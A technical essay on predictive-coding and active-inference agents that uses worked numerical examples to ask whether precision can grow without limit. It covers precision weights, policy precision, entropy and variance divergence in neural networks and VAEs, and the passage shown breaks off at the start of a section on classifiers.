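# Whether precision in a scaled-up predictive agent can grow without limit

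## Predictive agents, precision, and why its upper limit matters

A predictive agent perceives, learns and acts by predicting its inputs and reducing the errors in those predictions. Neuroscientists developed the idea as a theory of the cerebral cortex, but the mathematics applies to any system with inputs and a model of where they come from, and researchers have built artificial agents on it. In all such agents, precisions determine how much each error counts. A precision is the inverse of a variance and represents how tightly the agent assumes a belief or signal clusters around one value. Because a variance can shrink towards zero, a precision can in theory grow towards infinity. Whether it could also do so in a working artificial agent given more data, a larger model and better instruments depends on what limits precision. The possible limits are noise in the world, change in the world,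 prior assumptions about how large a precision should be, and the harm that too much precision does.

### Predicting, and correcting the prediction

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, trace predictive coding to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference. Engineers later used prediction in video transmission. Most of a frame repeats the one before it, so a sender can subtract the old frame from the new one and transmit only the difference. Predictive coding applies the same idea to the brain. Each layer of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the prediction error travels upwards.

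In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small network of this sort that reproduced an odd response of some visual neurons. These neurons fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they cover and stay quiet when the bar continues. In the network, a higher layer predicted that the bar would continue, and a unit signalled an error when it did not. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later recast the network as approximate Bayesian inference, which introduced precision, a quantity the original network did not have.

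An agent of this kind needs a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes produce its inputs, which consists of a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood, p(o|x), gives the probability of an observation o if the hidden state of the world is x. The prior, p(x), gives the probability of x before the observation arrives. For example, an agent that monitors room temperature might have a prior centered near 20 °C and a likelihood under which the thermometer shows the true temperature give or take half a degree. The agent combines the two to predict a reading, and the prediction error is the actual reading minus the predicted one. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution that the agent stores and updates, and the term does not imply consciousness.

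Ideally the agent would reason backwards from the reading to the temperature by Bayes' rule. That requires a sum over every possible state of the world, which is usually out of reach. The agent instead minimises a substitute that it can compute, the variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise (the negative log-probability) of the observations under its model. If all the distributions are Gaussian, or bell-shaped, and there is one hidden state, the free energy is, up to a constant,

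F = ½ [ Π_o ε_o² + Π_x ε_x² − ln Π_o − ln Π_x ]

Here ε_o is the error in predicting the observation, ε_x is the difference between the agent's current estimate and its prior expectation, and Π_o and Π_x are the corresponding precisions. Each squared error is multiplied by its precision, so doubling a precision doubles the contribution of the same error. The logarithms matter only when the agent estimates the precisions themselves.

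*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists perception, learning and action as three ways an agent can reduce this quantity. In perception, the agent revises its estimate of the hidden state. In learning, which is slower, it revises the parameters of the generative model. In action, it changes the world so that the observation fits its prediction. Active inference adds action to predictive coding, and it treats goals as predictions that the agent makes true. For example, if the agent's prior sets the room at 20 °C and the thermometer reads 17 °C, the agent can revise its estimate of the temperature or switch on a heater.

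Precision affects action as much as perception. In Millidge and colleagues' equations, the push towards an action is the prediction error multiplied by the sensory precision and by the action's effect on the observation. They also report a 2019 result by Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley that the PID controller, which is widely used in industry, is a special case of predictive coding, and that the gains an engineer tunes on it are precisions. More elaborate agents compare policies, which are sequences of actions, by the free energy that each should lead to. A further parameter, policy precision, sets how strongly these agents prefer their best-rated policy.

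*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes active inference as a set of axioms for building models, which fits its record better than describing it as one fixed mechanism. Models built from these axioms can differ, so a finding about precision in one may not hold in another.

### Precision and the one-step update

*The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes precision as encoding "How much do I trust this information". Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance. A thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of half a degree has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4, while a belief with a standard deviation of one degree has a precision of 1. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a hundredfold rise in precision reduces the standard deviation only tenfold.

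The simplest complete example of precision at work is the bottom level of the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a model of how an agent tracks a quantity that moves. Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, derive two equations for it:

posterior precision = prior precision + sensory precision

new estimate = old estimate + (sensory precision ÷ posterior precision) × prediction error

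The fraction in the second line is the precision weight, also called the gain or learning rate: the share of the error that passes into the belief. Let the agent expect 20 °C with a precision of 1, and let the thermometer, with a precision of 4, read 22. The posterior precision is 5. The weight is 4/5, so the belief moves 80% of the way to the reading and settles at 21.6. Its standard deviation has fallen from 1 degree to about 0.45. Other starting values, with the same expectation and the same reading, give quite different agents:

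| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Posterior precision | Precision weight | New estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 21.60 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 20.40 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 21.98 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,004 | 0.004 | 20.01 |

The agents in the last two rows both end up very sure, but one follows its thermometer almost completely and the other almost ignores it. We therefore can't tell from high precision alone whether an agent is open to evidence, because that depends on where in the model the precision is. The weight always stays between 0 and 1, however large the precisions become.

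The first equation does not include the size of the error. A reading of 40 °C would move the estimate much further than a reading of 22 °C, but either would leave the agent with a posterior precision of 5. In this update, confidence grows with every observation, even one that disagrees with the prediction. If the temperature of the room never changed, each reading would add another 4 without limit, so the agent would reach a precision of 41 after ten readings and 4,001 after a thousand.

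Volatility is how fast the hidden state of the world changes, such as the temperature of a room, and stochasticity is how noisy each observation of that state is, such as a thermometer reading. Mathys and colleagues illustrate their model with a financial security. The returns an investor observes are a noisy copy of an underlying return (stochasticity), which itself changes over time (volatility). An agent cannot read either quantity directly from its inputs. Limanowski and colleagues stress that the brain cannot tell from sensory signals alone how reliable they are, so it has to infer their precision. That inference starts from a hyperprior, which is a prior belief about a parameter of another belief, in this case about how large a precision is likely to be.

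### What scaling up could change

"Scaling up" an agent can mean at least five different things, and they touch different terms of the update.

In the case just worked through, where an agent gets more data about a fixed quantity, the precision of its belief about that quantity grows with the number of observations, but the precision of each observation stays the same. An agent with a million past readings knows the average temperature of a room extremely well, but it can still predict the next reading no better than the thermometer's scatter allows.

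More parameters affect precision less directly. A larger generative model may find a pattern in what a smaller one had to treat as noise. If draughts from a door cause half the variance in the readings, a model with a variable for the door can predict that half, and the precision of its predictions can rise from 4 to 8. In the standard theory, the agent's own estimate of precision would then rise too. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on neural networks that divide their work among specialised sub-networks, summarises the rule that precision rises when squared errors are smaller than the variance the agent expected, and falls when they are larger. But the agent must also estimate more parameters from the same data, and may be less sure of each. The net effect in large networks was largely unstudied when Millidge and colleagues wrote; they found relatively little empirical work on learnable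 precision in predictive coding at scale.

More sensors, or better ones, raise the sensory term directly. A second thermometer with the same precision and independent errors adds another 4. If both thermometers sit above the same radiator, they share an error, and the second adds much less than its full precision. Limanowski and colleagues describe a similar process in people, who estimate the position of their body better by combining sight and touch than by using either sense alone. The combined estimate is weighted towards the more precise sense. This weighting can mislead people, as in the rubber hand illusion, where a person sees a fake hand beside their own hidden one and comes to feel the fake as theirs. In Bayesian models, the illusion arises because vision is more precise than the felt position of the hand and because the person has a strong prior for having only one hand on that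 side.

Faster updating reduces the precision an agent loses between observations. In the filter of Mathys and colleagues, the hidden state drifts, which adds variance in proportion to the time since the last input. If the agent has a posterior precision of 5, and hence a variance of 0.2, and the room's drift adds 0.05 per minute, then after a minute without a reading the variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. If the agent looks again after six seconds, its precision is still about 4.9. Faster updating also brings in more readings per minute, though readings taken very close together tend to share their errors.

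Less noisy hardware reduces only the scatter that comes from the sensor itself. Millidge and colleagues attribute the noise in natural sensory signals partly to the statistics of the world and partly to noisy biological perceptual systems. Suppose the instrument accounts for 0.15 of the thermometer's variance of 0.25, and air turbulence that the model can't predict accounts for the other 0.10. A flawless instrument would raise the sensory precision from 4 to 10. Raising it further would require a richer model that could predict some of the turbulence too.

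Another, much easier way to raise precision is to change the stored number. A programmer can set the sensory precision to a million while the thermometer's readings still scatter by half a degree. The agent will then treat each reading as almost exact and be far more confident in its beliefs than its accuracy supports. This is called overprecision, and an agent that estimates its own errors badly can become overprecise without a programmer's help.

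### Precision and feeling

Part of the interest in an upper limit comes from theories of emotion. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) model valence, the positive or negative character of a feeling, as something an agent infers from the expected precision of its action model, which they treat as its running estimate of how well that model is doing. They simulated an agent that had to learn its way around a T-shaped maze and then cope when the context reversed. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, had instead defined valence as the negative rate of change of free energy, so it is positive while free energy falls, negative while it rises, and neutral while it holds steady. The two proposals can differ for an agent whose precision is enormous but constant. If its free energy is also steady, its valence is neutral under the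 second definition.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", consider digital minds with a greater range of welfare than humans have. If precision could grow without limit, that would be one premise of an argument that the intensity of such a mind's feelings could too. The argument also needs the premise that an agent feels greater precision as greater intensity, and researchers dispute even the weaker links between precision and feeling on which that premise would rest. *Consciousness in active inference* gives the most support, because it grounds phenomenal consciousness itself in an agent's estimate of the precision of its action model. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* accepts that feeling regulates precision, but notes that the support so far is a computer simulation and that the neural mechanism is unclear. Jiang and Luo (2025), in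 *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, deny that predictive processing alone can account for the subjective, evaluative quality of emotion.

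## What "without limit" could mean

Researchers use "precision" for at least four quantities, and only some of them can grow without limit. An inverse variance and a policy precision can take any positive value. A precision weight cannot exceed 1, and the entropy of a prediction over a finite set of options, which some researchers use in place of variance, cannot fall below zero. Limanowski and colleagues note that precision means something slightly different at each level of an agent's model. Millidge and colleagues, after reviewing the mathematics, call its exact meaning "quite uncertain".

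### Four quantities under one name

As an inverse variance, precision has no upper bound. If the thermometer's scatter fell from half a degree to a two-hundredth of a degree, its precision would rise from 4 to 40,000.

The precision weight is a share of the error, so it cannot exceed 1. With a prior precision of 1, raising the sensory precision (the inverse variance) about 250,000-fold, from 4 to 999,999, raises the weight by only about a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.999999.

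Policy precision, written γ, has no upper bound, but its effect on behaviour runs out. Novicky, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation*, give the standard rule in a simulation of how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, where lower is better, multiplies the scores by −γ, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total. For two policies whose scores differ by d, the better one has probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γd)):

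| Policy precision | Scores differ by 1 | Scores differ by 0.1 | Scores differ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

When the scores differ by 1, an agent with a policy precision of 20 chooses the worse policy about twice in a billion choices. Raising the precision to 2,000 or two million would hardly ever change its choice. Changes in precision affect behaviour mostly when precision is low. Limanowski and colleagues describe a simulated arm that had to point at one of three targets. When they lowered its policy precision enough, it could not settle on a target and stayed somewhere in the middle.

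The table also shows that γ affects choices only through its product with the difference it multiplies. A policy precision of 2,000 with a difference of 0.01 produces the same choices as 20 with a difference of 1, and if two policies tie, no policy precision makes the agent favor one of them. Some agents infer γ as they go, but they still use the same formula to choose.

Novicky and colleagues also treat sensory precision, and precision about how the world changes, as inverse temperatures. An inverse temperature raises each probability in a set to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. They count a sensory precision above 16 as high and one below 0.2 as low. If a cause produces one observation with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, a power of 16 sharpens these to 0.998 and 0.002, and a power of 0.2 flattens them to 0.52 and 0.48. The power can rise without limit, but the larger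 probability can't exceed 1.

Entropy measures uncertainty over a list of options. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is each option's probability. Kwisthout, Bekkering and van Rooij, in *To be precise, the details don't matter*, argue that an agent that predicts categories needs entropy to describe its precision, because variance does not capture how many categories there are. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero, which is the lowest possible value and means complete certainty.

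Entropy has a lower limit of zero when an agent predicts from a list of discrete options. For example, if the agent predicts temperature to the nearest whole degree, its entropy can't fall below zero. If it instead predicts temperature as a continuous quantity with a Gaussian distribution, the corresponding measure, differential entropy, drops by one bit each time the inverse variance quadruples, with no lower limit. Whether precision is bounded can therefore depend on how the designer set up the agent's predictions, even when the thermometer is the same.

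### Becoming surer by becoming vaguer

An agent can lower the entropy of its predictions without learning anything. In an example from Kwisthout and colleagues, an agent that is unsure which animal it is looking at gives probabilities of 0.20 to a robin, 0.15 to a nightingale, 0.19 to a lark, 0.22 to a brimstone butterfly and 0.24 to a peacock butterfly. The entropy is 2.30 bits. If the agent merges the species into "bird" (0.54) and "butterfly" (0.46), the entropy falls to 1.00 bit. For a more confident agent, which gives the robin 0.91, the same merger lowers the entropy from 0.61 bits to 0.29.

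The entropy over species equals the entropy over the two groups plus the average uncertainty that would remain about the species if the agent knew the group. For the unsure agent, merging the species into groups removes 1.3 bits of uncertainty because the agent no longer tries to predict the species.

Kwisthout and colleagues therefore split precision into two components, the level of detail and how unevenly the agent spreads its probabilities. They measure unevenness by dividing the entropy by the largest entropy possible for that number of options, so a score of 1 means every option is equally likely. The unsure agent's score rises from 0.99 to 1.00 after the merger, and the surer agent's rises from 0.26 to 0.29, so neither has become more decided by this measure.

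Kwisthout and colleagues also describe the merger as a way to remove a prediction error. Suppose you see a colleague leave the office with a mug and predict a trip to the coffee machine, but the colleague heads for the sink. You can redescribe both the prediction and the observation as "something to do with making coffee", and the error disappears. Or you can add detail to your explanation, for example that the mug was dirty, which would have led you to predict the sink. Adding detail keeps the prediction informative. Kwisthout and colleagues leave open how the brain balances certainty against information.

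Entropy alone is a poor guide to what an agent knows. An agent that predicts only that something will happen has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but its prediction is worthless. If a larger agent learns to tell larks from nightingales and starts to predict species where it used to predict "bird", its entropy can rise although it knows more. Comparing the precision of a small agent and a large one therefore requires both to predict at the same level of detail. Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, also treat the level of detail and the precision weighting of errors as separate matters of degree, and argue that both help an agent to behave successfully.

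### What is left of absolute precision

An inverse variance avoids this problem, but its size depends on the unit of measurement. A rangefinder whose readings scatter by one millimetre has a precision of 1 per square millimetre. In metres, the same scatter is 0.001, so the variance is 0.000001 and the precision is a million. The thermometer's precision of 4 becomes about 1.2 if the agent works in Fahrenheit. A claim that no agent can exceed a precision of 1,000 therefore means nothing without a unit. The thermometer agent's precision weight doesn't depend on the unit, because it is one precision divided by another.

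Multiplying every precision by the same constant, while leaving the readings and predictions unchanged, differs from changing units. A change of units also rescales the errors, so a precision times its squared error stays the same. Here the errors keep their size, so that product grows by the constant. The thermometer agent, with precisions of 1 and 4, moved from 20 °C to 21.6 °C after a reading of 22 °C. If a programmer multiplies both precisions by 1,000, the weight on the reading is 4,000/5,000, which is still 0.8, and the agent still settles on 21.6 °C. However, its posterior precision rises from 5 to 5,000, so the standard deviation it reports falls to about a seventieth of a degree.

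"Without limit" could refer to the signal-to-noise ratio, which Millidge and colleagues use to describe what sensory precision controls. Suppose the temperature of a room varies by about two degrees over a day, a variance of 4, and the thermometer's noise has a variance of 0.25. The ratio is 16, whatever the unit of temperature. A thermometer with a tenth of the scatter would raise it to 1,600, and the definition of the ratio sets no upper bound. Multiplying all the stored precisions by the same constant changes neither the estimate nor the ratio, because it scales the assumed variances of signal and noise equally.

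The overall level also sets the speed of updating in agents that approach their estimate gradually. In the networks that Millidge and colleagues describe, each error pushes on the estimate in proportion to its precision. For the thermometer agent, the estimate moves at a rate of

4 × (22 − estimate) − 1 × (estimate − 20)

which is zero at 21.6. Multiplying both precisions by ten leaves the resting point at 21.6 and makes the approach ten times faster. On a digital computer, which moves the estimate in discrete steps, this can go wrong. With a step size of 0.1, the original agent halves its distance from 21.6 at every step. With precisions of 10 and 40 and the same step size, it overshoots by more each time, going from 20 to 28 and then to −4. A programmer can cure this with a step size of 0.01, which restores the original sequence exactly. In this respect, the overall level of precision is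 a learning rate under another name. Millidge and colleagues make a related point about precisions that a network learns: in the linear case they are equivalent to natural gradients, a method that adapts the size of each step to the curvature of the error.

Finally, the overall level of precision sets the size of the error signal. When the agent rests at 21.6, the squared-error part of its free energy is 1.6, and after the thousandfold increase it is 1,600. This would matter if the agent compared the signal with a fixed alarm threshold, or if its hardware could only carry signals up to a certain strength. It also matters if the agent estimates its own precisions. As precision rises, the logarithmic terms lower the free energy only slowly, while the squared-error terms raise it in proportion, so such an agent has a reason not to multiply its precisions indefinitely.

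### Unbounded is not the same as infinite

A quantity can have no upper bound without ever being infinite. In a room whose temperature never changes, the precision of the thermometer agent's belief passes a million after 250,000 readings. With enough readings it would pass any other number, but it would always be finite.

The distinction matters because an agent with any finite prior precision can still learn from evidence. Suppose the agent expects 20 °C with a prior precision of a million, and a thermometer with a precision of 4 then reads 22 every time. The first reading moves the estimate by only 0.000008 of a degree. After 250,000 readings, the evidence weighs as much as the prior, and the estimate reaches 21. In general, the number of readings needed to move the agent halfway is its prior precision divided by the sensory precision. That may be far too slow to be useful, but the number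 is finite. With infinite prior precision, each reading has zero weight, so no number of readings can move the estimate.

Infinite precision also breaks the rule that multiplying every precision by the same factor leaves the estimate unchanged. The thermometer agent estimates 21.6 for any finite factor. If both its precisions are infinite, the weight is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, so the agent has no estimate when its sources disagree.

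No finite amount of noisy evidence can give an agent infinite precision, but a modeller can assume it. Novicky and colleagues assume that their agent's priors over its precision parameters are infinitely precise, so the agent can update its beliefs about which way the cube faces but not about its own precision.

Statisticians have a rule about certainty in propositions that are either true or false. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, adds it to the laws of probability and calls it Cromwell's rule. Under this rule, a proposition should have a probability of 1 only if it follows logically from what one already knows or assumes. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken", according to *Cromwell's Law*, a page from Understanding Uncertainty, a statistics programme at Cambridge.

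The arithmetic of updating explains the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard procedure, conditionalization. When an agent learns E, its new probability for X is its old probability for X and E together, divided by its old probability for E. If X had a probability of 1, then "X and E" was exactly as probable as E alone, so the division gives 1 whatever E was. A probability of 0 likewise stays at 0. The encyclopedia lists this preservation of full certainty as an objection to conditionalization, and some Bayesians have looked for better versions.

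Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* states the rule in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for a proposition to the probability against it. A probability of 1 means infinite log odds, and an agent that starts from finite log odds would need infinitely strong evidence to reach it. Suppose an agent gives one chance in a million that a coin has two heads. Each head doubles the odds. After 20 heads in a row the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour. The log odds rise by the same amount each time and have no upper bound, while the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. A single tail would still refute the hypothesis. An agent that started at exactly zero would stay there after any number of heads, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero.

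Lindley also notes that people who start with different opinions typically converge as data accumulate, until they know the quantity or have determined it "with considerable precision". Cromwell's rule allows precision to grow in this way. It excludes a probability of 1 for matters of fact but allows 0.999999999, and it sets no limit below 1 on how sure an agent may become.

An agent that conditionalizes on E gives E a probability of 1 from then on. The thermometer agent similarly takes for granted that the display showed 22 and is unsure only about the temperature of the room. An agent can therefore be completely certain of some things, such as its own records or a fixed setting, and still learn about everything else.

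### Three kinds of ceiling

If someone claims that a factor limits an agent's precision, we can identify the kind of limit by asking whether a designer willing to use any amount of resources could exceed it, and whether the result would still be a predictive agent.

A **constitutive ceiling** is an upper bound that a system cannot exceed and still be a predictive agent, even if a designer might be able to build a machine that exceeds it. The clearest candidate is infinite precision on every belief about the world. In such a machine, no prediction error could change any estimate or model parameter. It might go on heating the room towards 20 °C, but it would not perceive or learn. No finite precision rules out perception and learning in this way, because at any finite prior precision the weight on new evidence stays above zero.

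An **evidential ceiling** is the highest precision that the available evidence can justify. In an example from Kwisthout and colleagues, we can be fully confident in our model of a fair coin and still face one bit of uncertainty about the next toss. A designer could program a predictive agent to give heads a probability of 0.99, but the agent would be overprecise. Even with an unlimited budget, the designer could not make that probability accurate without giving the agent better evidence, such as a film of the coin leaving the hand. The ceiling can therefore rise as an agent gets more data or better sensors.

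A **design ceiling** is an upper bound set by the choice of constant, algorithm or machine, so a different choice could move it. If a program keeps every variance at or above 0.01, no precision in it can exceed 100 until someone changes that limit. The designer can raise the ceiling and still have a predictive agent, which can also be calibrated if the evidence supports the higher precision.

Some design ceilings can be mistaken for constitutive ones. Most computers store numbers in a 64-bit format with about sixteen significant digits. If the thermometer agent has a prior precision of 10^17, expects 20 °C and reads 22, the reading should add 4 to the precision and move the estimate by about 10^(−16) of a degree. Both changes are too small for the format to record, so the computer rounds them away. If it processes the readings one at a time, it will keep doing so however many arrive. The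 agent has stopped learning, as it would with infinite precision, even though its precision is finite. A programmer can fix this with a number format that keeps more digits, so the limit comes from the machine's design.

A level of precision can also be unwise without exceeding any ceiling. Suppose an agent rates the better of two policies lower by 1. With a policy precision of 20, it will try the better policy about twice in a billion choices and will probably never discover its mistake. With a policy precision of 1, it would try that policy about a quarter of the time. This is a good reason to choose the lower precision, but a designer who didn't care about the mistake could keep the higher one and still have a predictive agent.

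## Precision as an estimate of the agent's own errors

When an agent sets its own precision by minimising free energy, the best value is the inverse of its average squared error. If part of that error comes from noise that no model could predict, this estimate levels off however large the agent is, but it has no upper limit if the errors can shrink to zero.

### The best estimate

Suppose an agent has made n predictions with the same precision Π, and the squares of its errors add up to S. The part of the free energy that depends on Π is

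F(Π) = ½ [ Π S − n ln Π ]

The slope is ½ (S − n/Π), which is negative when Π is small, positive when it is large, and zero at

Π = n/S

If the squares of 100 errors add up to 1, free energy is lowest at a precision of 100, where it is about −180. It is about −171 at a precision of 50 and −165 at 200.

Millidge and colleagues find the same result for every layer of a predictive coding network, where the learned variance settles at the variance of that layer's errors. They also see a tension between this result and the common idea that precision implements attention. A strobe light has high variance and a constant, out-of-place block of bright colour has low variance, yet both attract attention. A precision that only tracks the size of errors cannot easily explain why both do.

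The rule can lower a precision as well as raise it. *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) simulated a two-joint robot arm that learned the precision of each sensor by gradient descent on free energy. After eight seconds, the position sensor of one joint froze. With fixed precisions, the arm missed its target because it kept relying on the frozen sensor. With learned precisions, it reached the target, and the mean squared error of its belief about that joint was 0.00005 instead of 0.0036. A method that detected the fault with a preset threshold and cut the sensor's precision to zero was about nine times more accurate still, but it needed data collected beforehand. The paper stored each precision as an exponential, which keeps it above zero but sets no upper limit.

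### The argument from irreducible noise

Suppose the thermometer agent gets a better thermometer, whose readings scatter around the true temperature by a tenth of a degree, a variance of 0.01. The agent's errors then come partly from this noise and partly from its own mistakes about the temperature. If the two are independent, their average squares add:

| Average squared error from the agent's mistakes | Average squared error in total | Best precision |
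|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 |

A larger model may move the agent down the table, but not past the last row. The estimated precision can still exceed 100 by chance, since an estimate from 50 errors is typically off by about 20%, and one from 5,000 errors by about 2%.

The argument for a ceiling has three premises:

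1. The agent chooses its precision by minimising free energy over its errors, with no other information about how large the precision should be.
2. Those errors are typical of the ones it will make on new observations.
3. Part of what the agent predicts is unpredictable from its inputs, whatever model it uses, and that part has a variance of at least v.

The average squared error is therefore at least v in the long run, so the precision cannot settle above 1/v, a ceiling set by the evidence.

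The argument is valid, so an agent whose precision grows without limit must violate a premise. Dropping the premise about other information usually makes the precision safer, since a hyperprior can keep it finite even when every error is zero. The premises that the errors are typical and that they never vanish are more vulnerable. If we put Π = n/S back into the free energy, we get

F = (n/2) [ 1 + ln(S/n) ]

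which falls towards minus infinity as S approaches zero. An agent that can remove all its errors on some set of data therefore has no best finite precision for that data.

### A model that fits one point perfectly

The simplest case is a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as coming from several bell curves, each with its own centre and variance. Suppose we fit two curves to 100 room temperatures. One curve is broad and covers all the readings, and we centre the other exactly on a single reading. Every time we make the second curve ten times narrower, the density it gives that reading rises tenfold. The density at the other 99 readings barely falls, because the broad curve still covers them. The likelihood, which is the density the model gives to the whole data set, therefore has no upper bound. In the formula, the narrow curve has one data point and zero error. A single curve could do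 this only if all the readings were identical.

Statisticians have known about this for decades. Mattei and Frellsen (2018) showed in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* that neural networks have the same problem. In the models they study, a network turns a random code into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the data. They prove that the likelihood is unbounded if the data are continuous and nothing keeps the variance away from zero, even when the network has only one hidden unit. Their proof sets the mean to one chosen data point for every code. The hidden unit keeps the variance near 1 for some codes and shrinks it towards zero for the rest, which in effect mixes a broad Gaussian with a narrow one.

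The resulting model is useless for generating data, because everything it generates clusters around one example. Mattei and Frellsen prove that such solutions exist but not that training will find them, though they think unregularised training is likely to move towards them. They propose setting a minimum variance, ξ, so that the log-likelihood of n data points with p dimensions can't exceed −(np/2) ln(2πξ). The problem also disappears if the outputs are binary, because the probability of an outcome, unlike a density, can't exceed 1.

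### Networks that learn their own variance

Researchers often train a neural network to predict both a quantity and the variance of its error, which may differ between inputs. A large enough network can fit every training point exactly. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* describes how, as the training errors vanish, only the logarithmic term in the loss still acts on the variance, driving it to zero at an accelerating rate.

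The estimate goes wrong because it assumes that the errors are typical. Suppose a network's squared errors add up to 0.001 on 1,000 training examples and to 12.5 on 1,000 new ones. The formula gives a precision of a million on the training data and 80 on the new data, and only the second indicates how well the network will predict. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) therefore proposes fitting the variance on data not used to fit the network's predictions.

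The alternative is regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) analyses networks with far more parameters than data and finds a sharp boundary between two kinds of behaviour when the penalty is weak. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) also derives abrupt transitions, and its numerical solutions agree qualitatively with the behaviour of practical networks. A small change in the penalty can therefore greatly change how a network behaves. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* argues that tuning the penalty is often infeasible for large models.

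Learned precision can also be too low. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with noise of standard deviation 0.01, so the correct precision was 10,000 everywhere. After ten million updates, the network still fitted only part of the curve. When they trained it on squared error instead, it fitted the whole curve within 100,000 updates.

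The cause is a feedback loop. Once the network fits one stretch of the curve, its errors there shrink and its precision rises towards 10,000. On a stretch where its errors are still about 0.3, its precision is about 11, because it treats the pattern it has not learned as noise. A squared error on the easy stretch counts roughly 900 times as much as one on the hard stretch, so training improves the easy stretch further and neglects the hard one.

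Seitzer and colleagues found the same behaviour when a network had to predict how objects move. It assigned high uncertainty to cases in which objects interacted in non-trivial ways and largely ignored them, although they were the most important. Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance. An intermediate power, which in effect weights errors by the inverse standard deviation, reduced the typical error on a simple sliding task from 0.019 to 0.006.

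The formula measures the agent's errors whatever their source. A low estimate may reflect a noisy world or a pattern that the agent could still learn, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone. An agent that mistakes its current estimate for the maximum possible precision may stop learning well below that maximum.

### Perfect reconstruction is not perfect prediction

Overfitting explains the divergences described so far, and more data would expose it. In variational autoencoders, however, precision can diverge even with unlimited data. The encoder turns an observation into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the observation from the code. The decoder's variance measures how far the reconstruction is from the observation.

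Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, assume Gaussian encoders and decoders, arbitrarily flexible networks, one learned variance for the whole decoder, and a code with at least as many dimensions as the data vary in. An image with a million pixels may depend on only a few dozen things, such as the position of a lamp, so the code can be much smaller than the image. They average over the true distribution of the data instead of a finite sample, and prove that for any decoder variance above zero, some smaller variance gives a lower loss. The optimum is therefore at zero variance, where the reconstructions are perfect.

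If the data have d measurements but vary in r dimensions, the loss near the optimum scales as (d − r) times the logarithm of the variance. When r is less than d, the loss therefore falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. Sensor noise normally makes every measurement vary independently, so r equals d and the loss has a finite lower bound. The best variance is still zero, however, unless the data are themselves Gaussian.

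An autoencoder can reconstruct noisy data with zero variance because its encoder has already seen the observation. If a thermometer reads 21.37, the code can store 21.37, noise included, and the decoder can return it exactly. The next reading will still scatter with a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree, so the precision of a forecast stays at 100 even as the precision of a reconstruction grows without limit. An agent's designer should check which of the two a reported precision describes.

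Pursuing better reconstructions also has a drawback. Dai and Wipf explain that a tiny improvement in reconstruction can outweigh any improvement in how the model spreads probability over the possible data. In their experiments on four data sets, learning the variance instead of fixing it made the generated images more realistic on two and less realistic on the other two. They got better results by training a second, small autoencoder on the codes of the first. On a set of celebrity faces, this lowered a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images from 60.5 to 44.4.

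Later work upheld the divergence but only partly supported Dai and Wipf's further claim that a model at the optimum would also learn the right surface, meaning the exact set of observations that can occur. *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data* (Koehler, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) proved this claim for linear models, but only because gradient descent favours the right solution among many whose loss is equally unbounded. In nonlinear models, training often produced a surface with too many dimensions. The reconstruction error still went to zero and the loss still fell towards minus infinity, so a model can reach unlimited precision while being wrong about which observations can occur. The paper also shows that the best decoder variance for any fixed networks is the average squared reconstruction error per dimension, which is the n/S rule. *Deep Generative Models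 through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, reports that other researchers have extended the divergence to models that are not autoencoders.

### Classifiers that grow ever surer

In classification, an inverse temperature diverges instead of an inverse variance. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. The proportions between the weights determine which class is more likely, and their overall size determines how close the probability is to 0 or 1. Policy precision has the same effect on the probabilities of an agent's choices.

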